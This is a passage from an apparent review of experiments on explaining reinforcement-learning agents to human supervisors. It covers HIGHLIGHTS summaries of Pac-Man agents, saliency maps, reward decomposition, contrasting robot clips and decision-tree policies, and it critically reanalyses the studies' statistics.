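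Shen and colleagues' critical states had higher entropy than the others, the opposite of the Berkeley definition. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with all the available ones, so a car that always swerves around an obstacle is in a critical state. Shen and colleagues look only at the variation among actions the agent might take, and an agent that always takes the same action shows none, however important that action is. Their method finds decisions where the agent's choice varies and affects the outcome. Supervisors might find a list of these more useful than a list of decisions the agent makes consistently, but the study did not test this.

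A robot can also learn when to ask for help. In a study with a physical robot, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compared learned requests with alerts triggered by a threshold and with no alerts. Teams explored significantly more area with the learned requests than in either other condition (p < 0.001 for both), and operators received fewer alerts than with the threshold. The robot asked mainly when it was unlikely to recover alone and when help was likely to make a difference.

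This way, operators don't have to remember examples and spot the right moment themselves. But an alert can fail if the estimates behind it are wrong. One based on the invented action values in the table would not go off at the ladder, because the car's estimates there look the same as on an empty road. A supervisor who already knew about that gap could still step in.

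## Summaries of how Pac-Man agents play

The driving experiment compared several ways of choosing examples of a policy's behaviour, so it could not show whether people would have done as well with local explanations. Later experiments with video-game agents compared global and local information. Most of them used Pac-Man, in which the player steers a round character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them for extra points.

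### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) introduced a method for making a short video of an agent's most important moments. They compare it to the videos sports scouts make of a player, except that the agent's video should include failures as well as successes.

The method scores each state by how much a wrong move could cost there:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

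The formula is like the one for critical states, but subtracts the worst action's value instead of the average. The program then works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 50 games while the program scores every state it reaches.
2. The program saves the first five high-scoring states it can, each with the play around it. A clip covers 40 consecutive states and ends ten states after the important one.
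3. Whenever a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring one in the collection, the new clip replaces the old one. The program waits at least 50 states between clips so that they don't overlap.

Suppose there is room for only two clips, and the agent reaches four crossroads in this order (the values are invented):

| Crossroads | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
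| 1. No ghost nearby | 50 | 49 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 2. Ghost on the left | 40 | 38 | 5 | 42 | 37 |
| 3. Power pill on the right, ghosts approaching | 30 | 28 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| 4. Ghost on the left again | 41 | 37 | 6 | 40 | 35 |

The program saves the first two clips, replaces the first with the third, and then replaces the third with the fourth. The viewer sees two clips of Pac-Man avoiding a ghost on the left and never learns what the agent does about power pills.

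A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for "diversity") prevents this by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already in the collection. The fourth crossroads most resembles the second and scores lower, so the program discards it and keeps the power pill.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poorly trained agent may not recognise which states are important, a weakness that critical states share. They also warn that viewers may give too much weight to a single event, because the clips do not show how often it happens.

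### The first tests

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips, and the first few clips of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would do so about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.008.

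The odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants mistook this for bad play. Just watching an agent for a while can therefore give the wrong impression of it.

A second experiment with 48 people compared both versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the diverse version. The two versions differed significantly only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games (p = 0.007). Participants often explained their choices by saying they had seen the weaker agent get caught or the stronger one eat ghosts.

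People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, they chose better with basic HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. This is a problem for supervision because someone with a poor summary may feel as ready to supervise as someone with a good one.

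### Important clips with and without heat maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested this kind of summary with and without a local explanation. One of the four researchers, Ofra Amir, had co-developed HIGHLIGHTS. They assigned 133 online participants to four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two saw randomly chosen clips, which mostly show common situations. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, which used green highlighting over the video to mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's current decision.

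No group received local explanations alone. A saliency map explains a decision in a single state, so someone has to choose which states to show, and that choice already conveys something about the agent's overall behaviour.

The three agents were neural networks trained with different rewards. One received the game's usual points, one received points only for power pills, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Each summary contained five clips of about three seconds, so participants judged an agent on about 15 seconds of play.

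Huber and colleagues also had to change the importance formula. Their version of Pac-Man has nine actions, several of which do the same thing, and the agents had hardly tried some of them. The estimated value of the worst action could therefore be arbitrary, so the researchers subtracted the value of the second-best action, instead of the worst, from that of the best.

The new formula finds different moments. In the worked example, the power pill would score 25. The two ghosts on the left would score only 2 and 1, because three of the four directions are safe there. Like the formula for critical states, it can miss states with one disastrous action, which may be the states a supervisor cares about most. It could also miss a vital move to the left if the agent had learned that "left" and "up-left" are equally good, since the gap between them would be close to zero.

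Participants first watched each agent's summary and described its strategy in writing. They also chose up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that were most important to its strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs. After each task, they rated their satisfaction with the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips with heat maps | Important clips | Important clips with heat maps |
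|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for picking important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction after describing strategies | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The p-values show which of these differences were significant:

| Measure | Important clips against random, no heat maps | Important clips against random, with heat maps | Adding heat maps to random clips | Adding heat maps to important clips |
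|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better agent | **0.014** | 0.180 | 0.062 | 0.307 |
| Satisfaction after choosing | 0.147 | 0.235 | 0.627 | 0.833 |
| Picking important objects | **0.008** | **0.00003** | 0.965 | 0.514 |
| Satisfaction after describing strategies | **0.021** | **0.035** | 0.677 | 0.710 |
| Written description of the strategy | – | – | – | 0.088 |

All five significant results (in bold) favour important clips over random ones, and none favours heat maps. Important clips clearly helped people work out what an agent was trying to do. They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only in the groups without heat maps.

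These p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double the smaller values. Four of the five results would still be significant, but the satisfaction result in the groups with heat maps would not (p = 0.07).

A one-sided p-value of 0.965 means that the result was in the opposite direction from the one tested. People who saw heat maps on random clips were worse at picking the important objects, scoring 0.73 instead of 1.50. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence that heat maps can do harm, though the original one-sided test could not detect this.

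With 17 tests, one or two false positives would not be surprising. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and only the difference in picking objects with heat maps present meets it. But the result for choosing the better agent is more believable than its p-value alone suggests, because it repeats what Amir and Amir found with simpler agents.

### Did people trust the right agent?

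Huber and colleagues measured what they call appropriate trust by having participants choose between agents, rather than asking whether they trusted an agent. Participants saw summaries of two agents and chose which should play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus if they picked the one that had scored more points over 10,000 recorded steps. Each person made three such choices, so guessing would give 1.5 correct answers on average. People who saw random clips averaged 1.63, hardly better than guessing, and people who saw important clips averaged 2.1.

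This measure has an advantage over a questionnaire because a summary that made both agents look impressive would not improve anyone's score. But it records only which agent a person trusts more. Participants had to choose one even if they thought both were hopeless or both were perfect. A participant could get all three answers right while greatly overestimating the best agent. Nobody watched an agent play live or decided when to take over from it, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervision.

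The two-by-two design also allows a comparison of global information (the choice of clips) with local information (the heat maps). Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of clips mattered more. The results clearly support this for understanding strategies, where people who saw important clips without heat maps scored 2.50 for picking objects, against 0.73 for people who saw random clips with heat maps.

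The same two groups chose the better agent 70% and 65% of the time. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on that 5-point gap, so the heat maps may have been as useful as the important clips. Averaged over both pairs of groups, important clips raised correct choices by about 11 points and heat maps by about 6, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The experiment therefore shows that important clips help people choose an agent, but not that they help more than heat maps do.

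As in the experiment by Menkes and colleagues, every group saw some kind of summary, so the study cannot show whether a summary is better than none.

### Why the heat maps helped so little

Most participants seem to have ignored the heat maps. When those in the heat-map groups justified their answers about an agent's strategy, fewer than a third of the justifications mentioned the green highlighting. The share was even smaller when they compared agents. Some participants complained that the highlighting was hard to see in a moving video.

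The heat map was also hard to interpret. In a pilot study, an agent's attention was spread widely because it had not yet learned which information mattered, but some people assumed it was considering more information and thought it was good. A heat map shows where the agent's attention is, but viewers must work out for themselves how this affects its decisions many moves later.

The maps also had a technical weakness. Huber and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed with the action being explained, so they could do little to show why the agent went left rather than right. The maps did depend on what the agent had learned, which the researchers confirmed by scrambling its neural network layer by layer.

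Some results suggest that heat maps could be useful. People who saw them with important clips described the agents' strategies somewhat better than people who saw the clips alone (average score 2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088), and more often noticed that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. Participants who had studied or researched AI also chose the better agent more often with heat maps, but each group had only four or five such participants.

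### A local explanation that did better than the clips

A different local explanation produced nearly the opposite result. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the heat maps with reward decomposition, which shows how much each of an agent's goals contributes to the value of an action. Instead of learning one value for each action, the agent learns a separate value for every kind of reward and adds them up:

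Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

One of the agents drove a simulated car and earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Before moving right, it might estimate a total of 28 future points, with 20 from the right-hand lane, 6 from lane changes and 2 from speed. A bar chart of these three numbers makes it easy to see that the agent is moving right mainly to earn points for being in that lane.

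Four groups again saw either important or random scenes, with or without bar charts. Septon and colleagues ran this design once with four highway-driving agents and once with three Pac-Man agents. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent favored, such as speed or the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent.

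| Comparison of correct answers | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Adding bar charts to random scenes | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| Adding bar charts to important scenes | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Important against random scenes, no bar charts | Not significant | p = 0.002 |
| Important against random scenes, with bar charts | Not significant | Not significant |
| Random scenes with bar charts against important scenes without | p = 0.017 | p < 0.001 |

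The local explanation therefore accounted for most of the improvement. The bar charts helped in both settings, whichever scenes they accompanied, while choosing important scenes helped only in Pac-Man and only without bar charts. The last row compares local with global information most directly, and local information did better both times.

The task largely explains this result. Participants had to say which rewards an agent valued, and the bar charts showed how much it valued each one. Participants who saw only clips had to infer this from how the agent moved. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The charts would have helped much less if the study had asked where the car was likely to crash.

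Part of the bar charts' advantage in the Pac-Man experiment came from how Septon and colleagues determined the correct answers. Pellets are far more common than ghosts, so the reward settings alone do not reveal what an agent prefers. The researchers therefore based the correct answers on the agents' actions and estimated values over several games, and the bar charts showed participants some of those same values.

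Each bar chart also told participants something about the agent's overall strategy. An agent's priorities stay much the same from one scene to the next, so a chart for one decision is a clue to the others, and participants saw five or eight charts per agent. A local explanation can teach people a general rule if the rule is simple and appears in nearly every decision. A heat map of one moment in Pac-Man shows no such rule, except perhaps that the agent attends to its immediate surroundings.

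The format also put the clips at a disadvantage. People who got bar charts saw still pictures instead of the short videos shown to the others, because a chart applies to only one moment. A still picture of an important state does not show how the agent reached it or what happened next, which may be why choosing important scenes added nothing when people also had the charts.

Septon and colleagues point to a few cases in which combining the two kinds of explanation seemed to help. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. With both kinds, 55% of answers about this preference were correct, compared with 44% with bar charts on random scenes, 26% with important clips alone and 18% with random clips alone. The confidence intervals of the first two groups overlap widely, so the extra benefit of important scenes could easily be due to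 chance.

For one Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets, both groups shown important scenes answered correctly about 30% of the time, compared with 20% and 12% for the other groups. The important scenes may have reduced errors, but accuracy was still no better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers.

In the highway task, satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the groups with better explanations gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the group that saw only random clips. People who saw important clips were about as satisfied as people who saw bar charts, although they gave significantly fewer correct answers. The study did not measure trust or supervision.

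### Experts' ratings of causal graphs

In *CausalXRL*, experts also rated local diagrams of cause and effect higher than global ones. The agent played a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and attack each other. The global graph linked quantities such as the number of barracks and the number of soldiers across many games. Each local graph applied to one moment and also showed the strength and direction of each influence.

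Eight experts in strategy games, each with more than seven years' experience, rated both kinds from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers recruited them through an email list for graduate students.

| Statement | Global graph | Local graphs | Difference in total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 | 1 |
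| They were satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4 |
| The explanations contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 | 5 |

The last column shows each gap multiplied by eight, the number of raters. The gap in understanding totals one point, so it would have disappeared if one expert had given a 5 instead of a 4. The other two gaps are larger but still come from eight people, and the researchers say the study was not designed for statistical comparisons.

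Besides differing in scope, the global graph lacked the strengths and directions that the local graphs showed, which may be why people found it less sufficient. The experts saw the global graph after watching a clip and listing the influences they had noticed, but they used the local graphs to answer questions about what would happen next. They may have rated the local graphs higher because those graphs had just helped them answer a question.

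On those questions, the experts gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with local graphs and 4 out of 8 without them. Without local graphs, they could still look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed, but they did not have the global graph. Local graphs may therefore help people predict an agent's behaviour, but the test does not show that they help more than global graphs.

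The trust questions also covered only the local graphs. The experts gave these graphs an average of 4.38 for confidence in the agents, 4.00 for being able to anticipate their next moves and 4.75 for reliability. Some of their comments favoured the global graph, and one expert said it revealed strategies that would normally take a long time to discover by watching.

### Putting the summary into words

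Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves, which made it harder to answer Septon and colleagues' questions about the agent's priorities. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model looks for the pattern instead. A program records 50 attempts at a task, converting every state and action into text, such as "move forward" or a list of the objects in view. GPT-4 Turbo then reads the record and summarises the agent's behaviour.

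The agents in this study moved around simple grids, unlocking doors and avoiding obstacles. According to one agent's summary, it usually avoided moving obstacles but sometimes took longer routes or made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together. A supervisor could use this plain description of a weakness that five clips might not show.

Participants preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well from the texts. This suggests that global explanations can work better than clips do, and that clips may have done worse than bar charts partly because of their format. However, identifying an agent from its description is very different from knowing when to take over from it.

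A language model's summary can describe behaviour that never happened, whereas a clip may be unrepresentative but shows something the agent really did. Admoni and colleagues compared the model's summaries with those of six experts in reinforcement learning, and found that the model captured the experts' main points without significant invention. The method also needs a program that can describe each state accurately in words, which is much easier to write for a small grid than for a busy road.

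## Comparing policies and predicting what a robot will do

Knowing an agent's general behaviour is useful when a person must make a decision that depends on it. Researchers have asked participants whether to keep a new version of an agent, which of two robots is better, and what a robot will do in a place where they have never seen it.

### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied people who correct an agent and then must decide whether the correction worked. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls on its way to a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

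In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and entered a better move wherever they disagreed with it. The software then searched six ready-made policies for one that agreed with the most corrections, and offered it as an update. The corrections covered only the boards the participant had watched, so an update could match them and still do worse on other boards. Solomon and colleagues warned participants about this.

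They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, in four groups:

| Group | What participants saw after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice about accepting it | 69 |
| Same board | The old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board picked at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
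| Salient contrast | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over all 18 boards. The salient-contrast group chose correctly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). The same-board group did best when correctness was based only on the board participants had just corrected. In the control group, where every update took effect automatically, 65% of updates improved the average score, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about 65% of the time.

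The largest difference concerned updates that made the agent worse. With salient contrast, participants judged 72.7% of these correctly, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group (p = 0.0002). The published test statistic matches 56 of 77 and 29 of 69 correct answers, respectively. People who saw a replay of the same board accepted most of the harmful updates, doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A replay can make a harmful update look like an improvement because it shows the board where the corrections were most likely to help.

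The salient-contrast group caught more harmful updates and was also slightly better at recognising helpful ones, both of which a supervisor needs to do. Its members had therefore not simply become more suspicious. The statistical tests treated all judgements as independent, even though some came from the same person, but this matters little for harmful updates because participants judged only about one each.

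However, the software could find the most revealing board only because it had the exact value of each ball and had scored both policies. It could also have shown participants which policy scored higher. No group received this information, so the experiment cannot show whether a demonstration works better than a score. Outside a game, there is often no agreed score to report or to use in choosing a demonstration.

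### Who should play the next round?

After the five rounds, participants decided whether the agent or they themselves would play another round, with a bonus that depended on the result. Delegation to the agent was most common after salient contrast:

| Salient contrast compared with | Approximate difference in delegation | One-sided p-value | Two-sided equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random board | 16 percentage points | 0.02 | 0.04 |
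| Same board | 13 percentage points | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| Control | 12 percentage points | 0.078 | 0.16 |

The differences in percentage points are calculated from the test statistics and group sizes. Only the comparison with random boards is statistically significant. With about 70 people per group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that a well-chosen demonstration makes people more willing to rely on an agent than a bare notice does.

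The salient-contrast group also had better agents by then, because its members had chosen better updates. Their final agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. The difference in agent quality may explain some of the extra delegation.

Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups and concluded that salient contrast improved the calibration of trust. This is plausible, but finding a significant difference in only one group does not show that the groups differ from one another. Whether delegating was the right choice also depends on how well the participant would have played. The salient-contrast group rated the agent 3.64 on average, on a scale where 4 meant that the agent was as good as the participant.

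Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations. The same-board group was much worse at spotting harmful updates, but it gave the highest ratings when asked whether participants could see how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the same-board replay.

### Clips of robots behaving differently

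Salient contrast builds on *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021), which describes a problem with making a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary for each agent, as in the experiments on choosing the better Pac-Man agent. Two good agents may handle the same important moments identically, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

The program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it also runs the second agent from that point for a few steps and compares where each ends up. The summary shows the five disagreements that led to the largest differences in how good the resulting positions were, according to the agents' own estimates.

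Seventy-four people used either these clips or separate summaries to compare agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. People who saw the disagreement clips chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs of agents. The separate summaries misled viewers because one clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs. Viewers called it indecisive, although it scored about twice as many points as the others. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction, so participants seem not to have noticed how well informed they were.

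A second experiment, in which 45 people judged the priorities of simulated cars, gave a weaker result. Disagreement clips were significantly better for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mainly because the separate clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* applied the idea to robots crossing a crowd of ten simulated pedestrians. The three robots were copies of one policy saved at different stages of training. A search program controlled the crowd to try to find situations in which two robots facing the same pedestrians would behave as differently as possible. The baseline clips used random crowd movements.

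Forty online participants compared the robots:

| Task | Contrasting clips | Random clips | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 114 of 120 (95%) | 65 of 120 (54%) | 50% |
| Rank three robots correctly | 26 of 40 (65%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% |

The paper reports no significance tests, but these differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Random clips were almost useless for comparing two robots, presumably because both robots handled most crowds well.

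Contrasting clips scored highly partly because the search favoured clips in which one robot had reached its goal while the other was still far away, which usually makes the better robot obvious. If the worse robot had happened to arrive first, the same method would have produced a convincing but misleading clip. As with HIGHLIGHTS, viewers cannot tell how often such situations occur, so they learn which robot is better but not by how much.

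Some participants were overconfident. About 80% agreed that the contrasting clips made it easy to tell the middle robot from the best, but 35% ranked the three robots incorrectly. So at least 15% must have found the distinction easy and still got the ranking wrong.

### Complete rules or only the differences

Contrast can also shorten a set of written rules. If an owner already knows how a robot behaves, the manual for a new version could list only what has changed. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find this easier than reading the complete rules. These explanations covered the whole policy, unlike Wu's contrastive messages in the firefighting task, which explained single decisions.

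Participants first memorised the policy of a character called Alice, who moves up in one half of a maze and down in the other, and stays put if blocked. They then used decision trees to predict the moves of another agent. For example, the agent might go right whenever its horizontal position is below 5 and otherwise act like Alice. A complete tree shows every move, while a contrastive tree shows only the exception and a branch labelled "same as Alice", so the reader has to remember what Alice does.

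Each person answered questions with both types of tree. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten.

| Size of the trees | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete tree easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete tree faster (p = 0.004) | Complete tree easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
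| Both large | Complete tree faster (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |

The main text gives a p-value of 0.007 for the case where both trees were large, but the appendix gives 0.00007. The test statistic is consistent with the smaller figure.

Complete rules worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and roughly as well when they were about twice as long. The contrastive tree was never significantly better on any measure, although its 92% accuracy in the last row suggests it might do better than a still longer list of rules. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and each percentage is based on only about 50 answers, so even a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

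These results are consistent with the success of contrasting clips. A clip shows both robots, so viewers can compare them directly, while a contrastive tree requires them to remember one robot's policy. The tasks also differed. People can choose the better of two robots by knowing only where they differ, but to predict a robot's next move, they also need to know what it does everywhere else. Alice's policy was new to participants, and owners who have lived with a robot for years might find "same as before" much easier to use.

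Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants (about 40%) for failing practice questions twice. These participants could not reliably use the rules of a simple policy after brief training, even with the rules on the screen. A decision tree may therefore be a poor way to brief untrained supervisors, even if it is accurate.

### Predicting what a team will do

Predicting what a team of robots will do is harder than predicting what one will do, because the robots' choices depend on one another. Suppose each of two rescue robots goes to the fire first in 60% of runs, but both do so in only 20%. Someone reading a separate chart for each robot would expect both to go there first, and would be wrong in 80% of runs.

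*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* introduced a summary that avoids this problem. It lists which robots do which tasks and which tasks must come before others, for the three most common plans in 100 simulated runs. Twenty participants used both this summary and a set of separate flowcharts to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01).

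Participants rated the team summary significantly higher for completeness, but not for the other six qualities, including trustworthiness. The trustworthiness ratings are weak evidence about trust in robots, because participants were rating the summary itself.

In a separate study, 21 people read answers to specific questions, such as when two robots would complete a task together or why they had failed to. The new answers beat simpler ones on every type of question, and participants rated them higher on all seven qualities, including trust. These answers explained particular events, so the study does not show that global summaries increase trust. The simpler answers were also a rather weak baseline. For the question of which tasks could come next, they left out tasks that were possible but not certain, while the new answers included both kinds.

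Admoni and colleagues compared written summaries with video clips in a study of 192 participants. Although 75.5% preferred the text, it did not help people identify the right agent significantly more often on any of three questions. On one question, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p < 0.001) but not significantly more accurate.

### Learning from a robot's supposed mistakes

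Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested this method in a student project. Thirty-nine participants learned how two simulated robots weigh costs and rewards, such as whether a taxi robot will cross mud to save a few steps. All of them watched the same correct demonstrations and received feedback on practice questions, which took one of three forms:

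- 14 people predicted the robot's route
- 13 predicted the route and explained their reasoning
- 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained the correct route

The wrong routes were mistakes people often made in an earlier study. Participants took a test straight afterwards, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

The form of practice did not significantly affect the number of correct routes on the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the later one (p = 0.87). It also had no significant effect on how serious people's errors were, how much their scores changed between the tests, or how they rated their understanding and effort. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses.

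The abstract nevertheless suggests that wrong examples and explaining one's reasoning improve retention. The basis for this is that average scores rose slightly in those two groups and fell in the control group, but the changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.59 for correct routes). The study was also too small to rule out a benefit. With about 13 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and only eight of the people who had explained their reasoning returned for the later test.

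Of the 25 people who explained their predictions in writing, 15 mostly reasoned about what the robot gains and loses. They generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. If this reasoning improves predictions, telling people what a robot values may help more than showing them further examples. But people who are good at such puzzles may just tend to reason this way.

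### Why prediction is not yet supervision

Most of these experiments did not measure trust in the robot, and none had people take over from a robot as it worked:

| Experiment | Trust in the robot | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | Yes, through the choice to delegate | Partly, through accepting or rejecting updates |
| Amitai and Amir | No, only which agent was better | No |
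| *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* | No, only which robot was better | No |
| Narayanan and colleagues | No | No |
| *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* | No, only trust in the summary or explanation | No |
| Narayan | No | No |

Prediction still matters because supervisors often have to act before the robot does. If they can't tell when it is about to make a mistake, they can only step in at random, and are as likely to override a good decision as a bad one. Unless the robot announces each decision in advance, they have to foresee at least some of its mistakes to do better than that.

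A high prediction score does not guarantee that someone can catch a robot's errors. Suppose a robot makes the right move 95 times out of 100. Someone who knows the right moves and assumes the robot will always make them predicts 95% of its actions but none of its errors. Someone else predicts only 85% of its actions but foresees all five errors. The second person can prevent every error, though they may also make up to 15 needless overrides. For supervision, the most important thing is to predict the errors, which are usually a small part of a prediction test.

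The prediction studies could not measure whether people recognise a robot's mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues generated their maze policies at random, so no move was right or wrong, and Narayan's robots always took the best route according to their own goals. A supervisor may foresee an action without realising that it is a mistake, like the vacuum's owner with the phone cable.

Studying the rules also takes attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in the video game Minecraft with a robot that gathered materials. They compared a decision tree of the robot's whole policy, a short status line and no explanation. In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions during interruptions. The explanations improved their higher-level awareness, which includes understanding the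 robot and predicting its actions. In the second experiment, people worked with the robot themselves. Novices did better with explanations, though the more detailed kind could overload them, while experts did worse. Paleja and colleagues conclude that experts lost more by attending to the explanation than they gained from it.

The clearest evidence that people can be better at predicting a system but worse at catching its errors comes from a study of apartment pricing, not robots. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its output. People who saw a formula with just two factors were best at predicting the model's output. But in the first experiment, people who could see a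 formula were less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The disadvantage shrank when people made their own estimate before seeing the model. It almost disappeared when people saw a note that an apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them from the apartment. A supervisor who has learned a robot's rules may likewise need a warning in situations the rules handle badly.

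## General rules of prediction models shown to ordinary users

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. The apartment-pricing model, for example, only gave an estimate, and the participant decided what the apartment was worth. Researchers have directly compared global and local explanations of such systems, and robot researchers cite the results. Pandeva found that participants did not trust a firefighting robot significantly more when it stated general rules, and cites one of these experiments as agreeing with that result and another as contradicting it.

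### What people prefer to read

The experiment that agrees is a survey about university admissions. Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, told respondents about Mary, an applicant who hoped that high test scores and a glowing reference would make up for poor grades. An AI system trained on past applicants had assessed her. Respondents rated four explanations of the system, two local and two global, on seven-point scales:

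| Explanation | Scope | What it shows | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local | Which factors mattered for Mary, according to a simple imitation of the model around her case | Above neutral |
| SHAP, one applicant | Local | How much each factor contributed to Mary's result | Below neutral |
| SHAP, all applicants | Global | How much each factor contributes in general | Below neutral |
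| Partial dependence plot | Global | How the chance of admission changes on average as one factor, such as grades, changes | Above neutral |

Sixty people responded, and 60% of them were new to AI. Aechtner and colleagues had expected these novices to prefer local explanations because they would be less overwhelming, but the novices showed no such preference. The partial dependence plot had the best ratings overall, LIME came second, and both SHAP charts came last. Novices liked the plot but not the global SHAP chart, while people with AI experience liked both. The kind of chart therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it was global or local.

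Respondents did not know which explanations were global, so the label could not have influenced them. However, everyone seems to have seen the charts in the same order. Each person's ratings on the different criteria also became more alike from the first chart to the last, which may mean that some respondents stopped considering each question separately.

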